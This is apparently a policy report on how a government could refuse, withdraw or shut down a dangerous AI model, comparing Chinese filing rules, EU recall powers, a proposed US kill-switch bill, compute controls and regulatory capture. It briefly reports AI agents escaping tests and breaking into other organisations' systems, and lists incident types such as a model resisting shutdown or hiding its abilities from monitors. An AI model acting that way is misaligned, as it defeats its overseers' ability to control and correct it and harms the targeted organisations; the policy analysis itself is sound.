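If Alder is Chinese, officials in Beijing may soon have a better chance of holding back Curlew than anyone in Washington. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The controls would also apply to models that contain restricted technology and run overseas. A week later Chinese state media reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration needed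 to publish models openly and license them abroad. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain exportable and promised simpler procedures for open-source releases, so Beijing does not seem to be planning to stop them.

Refusing to permit Osprey's release changes nothing, because Larch never planned to release it. The official needs a separate power to stop Larch from running the model, and a way to check that it has stopped. Larch's engineers would have to carry out the order, and they could restart Osprey that evening without any customer noticing. If Larch rents its computers, the cloud company could at least confirm that the chips had gone idle. If Larch owns them, the official would need inspectors or automatic records.

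### China's control of distribution

The Chinese system covers far more developers than an American official could watch individually. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dual filing, in which a company files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its generative service with the CAC's provincial office. An app that uses someone else's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

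The Cyberspace Administration of China published the most recent totals on 20 November in a notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives those for August.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered that use a filed model |
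|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

As ABC Color points out, these are not counts of models or companies. One company can file several services, and hundreds of apps may depend on a few models.

In September and October the authorities completed 133 filings, or about two a day. That pace is possible partly because the tests are fairly standard. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024, listed 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company had to test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per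 cent of a sample of harmless ones. The document mentioned malicious software and biological weapons as risks to watch, but set no comparable test for them. Heron, which can break into hospital computer systems, could probably pass by answering political questions carefully.

Filing is still slow by the industry's standards. GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing had cut the average to two months by February, partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance. That is longer than the median time a model stays in the lead.

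The word "filing" also makes the system sound weaker than it is. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that officials turned a light registration requirement into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. He works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and offers this as a warning to Washington. His description seems fair, because a company that can't complete the filing can't lawfully offer its service to the Chinese public.

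Developers who want Chinese customers have to come to the authorities, so the authorities don't have to find every developer. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, which makes an unfiled service easy to spot. Since 2023, Chinese rules have also required app stores to check the filings of apps that generate synthetic content, and to reject or remove apps that break the rules. China's network controls block many foreign services that have not filed. Even Apple has to file, and a November headline from Yicai, which published *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reported that Apple Intelligence had completed a filing for use on tablets and laptops.

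Officials also check services after launch. In July the CAC announced the first results of an enforcement campaign involving Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

An American law could copy part of this by requiring app stores and cloud marketplaces to offer only models with a clearance number. Four companies would then do much of the checking, and the rule would cover Sedge as easily as Larch, no matter how many start-ups there were.

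But control of distribution suits China's purpose better than the official's. A censor succeeds if most people never see a forbidden answer, even if a few determined users get around the block. The official wants to prevent attacks on hospitals, which those few users could still carry out. The Chinese rules also exempt companies that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the rules would not cover Osprey.

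### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union lets developers release general-purpose models without prior permission, but its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

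A fine of 3 per cent of Larch's $8 billion revenue would be $240 million, or 24 days of Heron's sales. Larch might pay that to keep a profitable model on the market, so the power to withdraw the model is the stronger threat. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

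By early December the Commission had only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th and describes two sets of requests. One set, sent to developers that the Commission didn't name, concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

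Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received requests too. It also says that publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a developer from the duties that apply to the most capable models. Alder would therefore have to comply if it offered Curlew in Europe. But a European recall order would be no better than an American one at retrieving copies.

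In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

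About four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach and those replies. If Heron were refused permission, an open model might catch up within the same amount of time. The Commission might act faster in an emergency than it did when investigating past failures, but nobody yet knows how quickly it could withdraw a model.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were contesting its reach. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission could act over Osprey only after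 it had escaped. A stronger argument for acting earlier is that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess the dangers of developing them, as KultureGeek notes when discussing the research exemption.

The Commission still leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Under a permission regime, the company's opinion would not decide whether the model is released.

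### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would give American officials a clearer power to shut down models after release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to cut off a user, stop a model from answering or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after a serious incident.

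The bill would cover a model if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million and its operator offered it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Revenue from Larch's other models probably counts towards the $500 million. But if a court decided that "such technology" meant Heron alone, a new model would not be covered in its first year, because it would have had no sales the year before. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days and then every year.

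The official could issue an emergency order only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage also counts. Laboratory evidence that Heron can attack hospitals would not be enough. If a criminal used Heron for such an attack, the official might have to wait for ten deaths before using the emergency power.

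Once an order was in force, the bill would favour the government. Larch could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but Heron would stay off in the meantime. If officials did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically, the opposite of a default clearance. Larch could then go to a federal appeals court. Larch would have to preserve the weights so that it could restore Heron if it won. Under the bill, officials would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions, which would matter to a hospital that depended on Heron.

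Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice what Larch earns from Heron, so Larch would have good reason to comply. The fine might not deter a much larger developer. If OpenAI's revenue is really near $70 billion a year, the company would earn back each day's fine in about two and a half hours. Such a firm would probably worry more about a court order, which the department could ask the Attorney General to seek.

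The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made it topical. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during a structured test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents during such tests and applies only to systems a company offers to others. Larch could therefore keep using Osprey no matter how badly it behaved.

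On 26 November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu, who had just won a place in the House Democratic leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. Republican Representative Brett Guthrie had also spoken in favour of a kill switch. A kill-switch requirement would be a useful addition to a permission regime because it would make developers prepare to withdraw a model before anyone ordered them to, but it would be a poor substitute for one because it can't prevent the first disaster or recall published weights.

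### If there are too many developers to watch

If dozens of companies learn to build models like Heron, the official could try to control the supply of computing power instead. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world cloud computing market. These companies are easier to find than a new start-up, and they could alert her to a large training run before the model existed.

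In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. Suppose a stricter rule made every cloud company report any customer using 10,000 or more chips at once. The table shows how many chips each of the earlier models would need to finish training in 90 days if each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

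| Model | Training compute (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | Yes |
| Curlew | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 39,000 | Only if Alder uses a cloud company that must report |
| Plover | 6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 | Yes |
| Wren | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | No |

The rule would identify Sedge before it had any revenue, which is an improvement on watching a list of well-known firms. But Sedge could avoid the rule by training its model Plover on 9,000 chips for a little over six months. A limit on total computing over a year would cover that training run, though cloud companies would have to track customers for longer and share records with one another.

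The threshold would also go out of date. Even at the slower rate of improvement estimated earlier, in a little over two years a developer could match Heron using fewer than 10,000 chips, and faster chips would make this possible sooner. Lowering the threshold would cover more universities, drug companies and weather forecasters, whose large computing jobs can look much like AI training from outside.

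Controlling who *runs* a model is harder still. A gang might need only 64 chips to run a model like Kimi K3, and many legitimate businesses rent that many. Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 such customers, and five of them use Curlew for attacks. A monitoring system that flagged all five and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would still flag about 500 innocent customers. The company could look for the digital fingerprint of Curlew's published file, but an attacker could evade that check by changing a single number in the weights.

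To do better, the company would have to examine what its customers were running. That could expose a hospital's patient records or a law firm's documents. It could also reveal Larch's training methods to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which build competing models. The official could limit this exposure by collecting only names, dates and numbers of chips unless a judge approved a closer look. That information would be enough to discover a new developer, but it would rarely show whether a customer was running a forbidden model.

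Another drawback of chip controls is that they give foreign developers a reason to find other suppliers. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has reportedly begun designing its own chip for running models, to reduce its reliance on Nvidia and Huawei as American export controls tighten. If it succeeds, Washington will have less control over where people can run Chinese models, even if developers still need foreign chips to train them.

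## Watching who gains from the regime

All the controls described so far work better when few firms can build a model like Heron. Critics suspect that a permission regime would help keep the number small. They argue that complying costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, which keeps new firms out. The regime would then preserve the concentration it depends on and benefit the firms it is supposed to control.

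### Does the regime keep new firms out?

The regime depends mainly on there being few developers the official can't compel. A tenth American developer would give her more work but wouldn't weaken her refusal of Heron, because she could refuse that firm's model too. Her refusal loses its value when a developer she can't compel has the same capability, and American compliance costs do nothing to discourage such developers. If those costs drive out Sedge but not Alder, Larch has one less competitor and hospitals are no safer.

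The table below gives numbers for testing the claim about costs. It reuses IFP's rate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee and assumes a fee of $4 million, similar to the FDA's. The compliance team of 20 is a guess. The other figures come from the earlier comparison of Heron and Plover.

| | Larch, with Heron | Sedge, with Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $400 million | $70 million |
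| Compliance team for a year | $7 million | $7 million |
| Application fee | $4 million | $4 million |
| Team and fee as a share of training compute | 3% | 16% |
| Team and fee as a share of annual revenue | 0.1% | 55% |
| AI spending not covered by sales during a 30-day review | None | $9 million |

Supporters of licensing usually reply that training costs far more than compliance. This is clearly right for Larch and mostly right for Sedge, whose investors have already funded $400 million of AI spending and are unlikely to give up because of $11 million in compliance costs. Waiting is a bigger problem for Sedge, because a 90-day review would cost it about $28 million in spending that its sales don't cover. Together with compliance, that is more than half of what it spent on training Plover. Larch would lose far more in sales, but revenue from its other models would still cover salaries.

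The reply will also get weaker as training gets cheaper. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 2.8 each year and computing prices stay the same, then two years from now a firm could match Plover for about $9 million. The compliance team and the fee would then cost more than the training.

Another common reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed compulsory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The requirement would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Sedge falls well below both amounts, so it would pay nothing, but it could also release Plover without a test.

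Sedge would also face the full cost once it grew. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) comments on OpenAI's rival proposal and describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the leading group. She argues that whether this protects the incumbents depends on where the threshold sits and who pays. A firm close to the threshold might sell itself to Larch, which already has a compliance team.

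A better exemption would waive Sedge's fee and most of its paperwork but still require the test. Ten government testers working on Plover for a month would cost about $290,000 at IFP's rate, and computing for a hundred runs of AISI's network test would cost less than $50,000. Taxpayers could easily afford that for every start-up with a model above the public screen.

Approval could help a newcomer, since a hospital that has never heard of Sedge might trust a model that the government has tested. But Sedge would then depend on getting a test promptly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't been through a recognised safety evaluation. Under that rule, Sedge would lose government contracts as well as time if the queue for testing were long.

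So the circular argument is weaker than it looks, at least while training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compliance costs explain little of why there are so few frontier developers today. Slow reviews and unequal access to them could do more than compliance costs to keep the number small.

### What the government can demand

A government that can stop a release can use that power to settle other disputes. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic shows how one can start. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later,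 on 3 March 2026.

Courts in California and Washington reached opposite results partly because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which called the government's record "slim", rejected the designation under one statute. The appeals judges in Washington upheld it under the other on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges required only a reasonable finding of risk, not evidence of bad intent. The judges cited Claude's refusals to answer an agency's researchers and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

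Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain.

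Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the court that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". The Pentagon's defenders see the dispute as an ordinary buyer's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. He has a point, because an army that can't rely on a model in battle has a good reason not to buy it, but that doesn't justify keeping the model from everyone else.

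A permission regime would make it easier to confuse the two. Suppose government contracts bring in 5 per cent of Larch's revenue, or $400 million a year. If each day of delay to Heron costs Larch $10 million, a 40-day delay would cost as much as losing those contracts for a year. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court, in an earlier ruling in the Anthropic case, described the harm to the company as "relatively contained". The harm from refusing to let the company release its models would be much harder to describe that way. Castro argues that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of a company's commercial releases.

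The choice of regulator matters for the same reason. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models the voluntary framework covers. An official deciding whether Heron needed a review could therefore work for the same department that was fighting Larch over a contract. Representative Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). OpenAI also prefers the Commerce Department's testing centre to the NSA (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*).

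A civilian department has conflicts of interest too. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the smuggling investigation that prompted much of the criticism. Whatever the inquiry finds, neither the official who decides on Heron nor her close family should own shares in AI or chip companies.

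Officials can also ask for something in return for permission. Loesel imagines them starting with a reasonable condition, such as safeguards against building cyber weapons, and ending by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with free-market groups like his, also fears secret demands about what models may say. A law could reduce this danger by listing the harms that conditions may address and requiring every condition to appear in a written decision. If an official then asked Larch to change Heron's answers about the president, Larch could challenge the request in court.

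Choosing who gets a model early is another way to reward friends. In August it was unclear who the "trusted partners" in the American framework would be, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, without public rules, could secretly give new models to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee.

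A commercial version is probably more likely. Suppose two companies sell software to hospitals and only one gets Heron during a twelve-day preview. That company can find and fix its flaws first, then tell customers that its rival's product is less safe. The official could avoid this by offering early access to every supplier that passes a security check and has software in use at more than a certain number of hospitals. She could publish the list of partners once they had fixed the flaws.

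### What developers can demand

Developers can bargain too, because the regulator needs their help. Larch could send its best engineers to a friendly official and lawyers to a strict one. It could also submit its records on the last permitted day, in a form that is correct but nearly unreadable. Even with the power to make Larch hand over information, the regulator can't easily force an engineer to suggest a test that would embarrass the company.

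Larch has more leverage if the state already depends on its products. Suppose hospitals and the army use an older Larch model. Larch could warn that a long review of Heron would take engineers away from maintaining the older model, and the official would find it hard to tell whether this was a threat or a real staffing problem. The judges in the Pentagon case worried about a similar dependence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they considered it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Even so, according to the former officials, the Pentagon has remained interested in Mythos while excluding its developer.

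Two precautions would help. Government departments that depend on a model could keep a second supplier ready, although they have little choice with only three leading American developers. The law could also require Larch to maintain its existing products during any review and penalize it for stopping.

Developers may gain most by helping to write the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The companies had therefore already written much of what the laws now require. This doesn't prove that they got their way, because legislators may have found the existing practices sensible or easier to enforce.

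The unpublished federal framework is a more direct example of unequal access. On 4 August the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on its contents. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations, although attendees included "a variety of smaller companies", according to Fortune (2026).

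The briefing is weak evidence that the large developers wrote the framework, because they had not seen the details before the meeting either, as Semafor reported that day. But they did get useful advice there. According to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. If Larch knew this and Sedge didn't, Larch could time its application for the last weeks of development, while Sedge might submit an early version, have to start again and spend another $9 million waiting.

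The framework excludes open models, and its definition of a covered model leaves "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" unclear, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The exclusion could help firms that publish their weights, since they avoid a review that may delay their competitors. But Nolan found that some of these firms feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. A start-up that sells to banks would probably worry more about approval than one that sells to hobbyists.

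In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and more than two dozen other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The signatories included Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards and the procedure made public. Their proposal would remove most of Larch's advantage with almost no loss of security, because knowing when to apply doesn't help an attacker.

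### The blueprints and the alternatives

OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's plan would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. On the ladder at the start of this report, OpenAI's plan counts as compulsory testing without a veto.

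OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for their decisions and that safety needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also says a law should not lock in the present structure of the industry. Khan replies that the plan claims to protect against this but does not set out how. She also objects that the centre would develop its test methods with the firms it tests, although the government could acquire the skills to do this alone.

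The plan would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrides those laws before the federal tests exist, developers could face neither the laws nor the tests. That gap would benefit OpenAI more than any other part of the plan would, so Congress should let the override take effect only after the testing centre has shown it can finish reviews on time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail compulsory safety tests (Turan, 2026). He compared AI with aircraft and said that voluntary disclosure was no longer enough. Two days after Anthropic published his proposal, the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models.

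The thresholds would bind Anthropic and spare smaller competitors, which counts against the cynical view that Anthropic wants a law only rich companies can comply with. They fit better with a different commercial motive. If Larch wants to spend longer on safety but fears losing customers to a less careful rival, it gains more from a rule that delays both firms than from a promise to delay alone. A company can have this motive and also be sincerely concerned about safety, and the official can judge whether the rule would work without knowing which is stronger.

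The main positions differ over whether the official could stop Heron:

| Proposal | Could she stop Heron? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Yes, if it failed independent tests | Voluntary disclosure no longer matches the danger |
| OpenAI | No, but Larch must publish the findings | Developers should stay responsible for releases |
| Third Way | She could release it in stages, with defenders first | Temporary decisions are easier to correct |
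| Center for American Progress | Yes, temporarily, with disclosure and access to courts | No president should hold this power alone |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes, under a fixed procedure | Developers have weakened their own commitments |
| Castro, for the Center for Data Innovation | No | Permission makes technical decisions political |
| Loesel, for the James Madison Institute | No | Officials would use it to win concessions |

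Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't trust the companies' own standards. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years. Under its proposal, developers would advise on the rules, but the government would set them. The government would also do the first checks itself, because no market of independent auditors exists yet.

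Castro and Loesel both want voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's centre instead. They are right that a formal power to refuse would give officials more leverage than they have now. But the secret framework, the undefined partners and the delay to GPT-5.6 all came from a nominally voluntary system. Without a statute, OpenAI had no deadline to rely on and no formal refusal to appeal. Castro notes that officials could impose conditions through government contracts, so rejecting a permission regime wouldn't remove the danger he describes.

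Another alternative is liability, which makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Castro compares AI models to speech, where the law punishes defamation and fraud afterwards instead of requiring approval first. Liability avoids both the approval queue and the risk that an official might abuse it. It should also work fairly well on Larch, which has $8 billion a year to lose.

Liability alone would give Sedge too little reason to be careful. If Plover helped criminals do $500 million of damage to hospitals, Sedge would go bankrupt long before it had paid for it all. Congress could make every developer buy insurance, but the premium would be another fixed cost for a newcomer, and the insurer would want to test Plover before setting the price. Liability would be more useful alongside a permission regime, particularly if approval did not protect Larch from lawsuits.

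### How to recognise capture

Regulatory capture is hard to detect because a captured regulator approves most applications, as does a regulator that is satisfied with them. Watchdogs could look for several signs of capture, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Better comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Officials never refuse one firm | It makes safer models | Firms with similar test scores |
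| Newcomers wait longer | They send incomplete applications | Only the days when officials were holding up the review |
| Reviewers leave to work for Larch | Few other employers need their skills | A fresh review of some of their past approvals |
| Findings on American models stay unpublished | They contain secrets | Summaries published after a fixed delay |
| A refusal follows a public quarrel | The model really is dangerous | The technical staff's written recommendation |

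Refusal rates would take years to reveal much. In the earlier example, an imperfect test led the official to refuse about 11 per cent of models. If she treated every firm equally, one that submitted ten typical models would still have about a 30 per cent chance of no refusals. That chance would fall to roughly 5 per cent, low enough for a clean record to look suspicious, only after about 25 submissions.

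Review times are more useful because every application produces one. Suppose three newcomers wait 58, 55 and 60 days, while Larch's last four models each took 20 to 30. That gap would justify an investigation even though the official has refused no one. She should publish when each application arrived, when it was complete, when she asked questions and when she decided. Otherwise she could blame applicants for her own delays.

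Rules on staff leaving to join developers need more care, since a ban would drive away many of the people the regulator needs. A one-year wait would be reasonable for anyone who had led a review of the hiring firm's model. During the wait, a different team could repeat a few of the tests. If the second team often found dangers that the first had missed, that would be a problem whether or not the reviewer had meant to please a future employer.

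The most worrying sign so far may be that the American testing centre stopped publishing assessments of American models in June, so outsiders can't compare what its testers found with what officials decided. In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for records about the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to Gold. A permission regime should disclose such information without a lawsuit. It could publish a short summary of each decision within 90 days and give the full record to a congressional committee and an inspector with the necessary clearance.

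Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies and ties between the White House and industry. The chairs can subpoena records only if someone kept them, so a licensing law should require officials to log every meeting with a developer about a pending model and every call from the White House about one.
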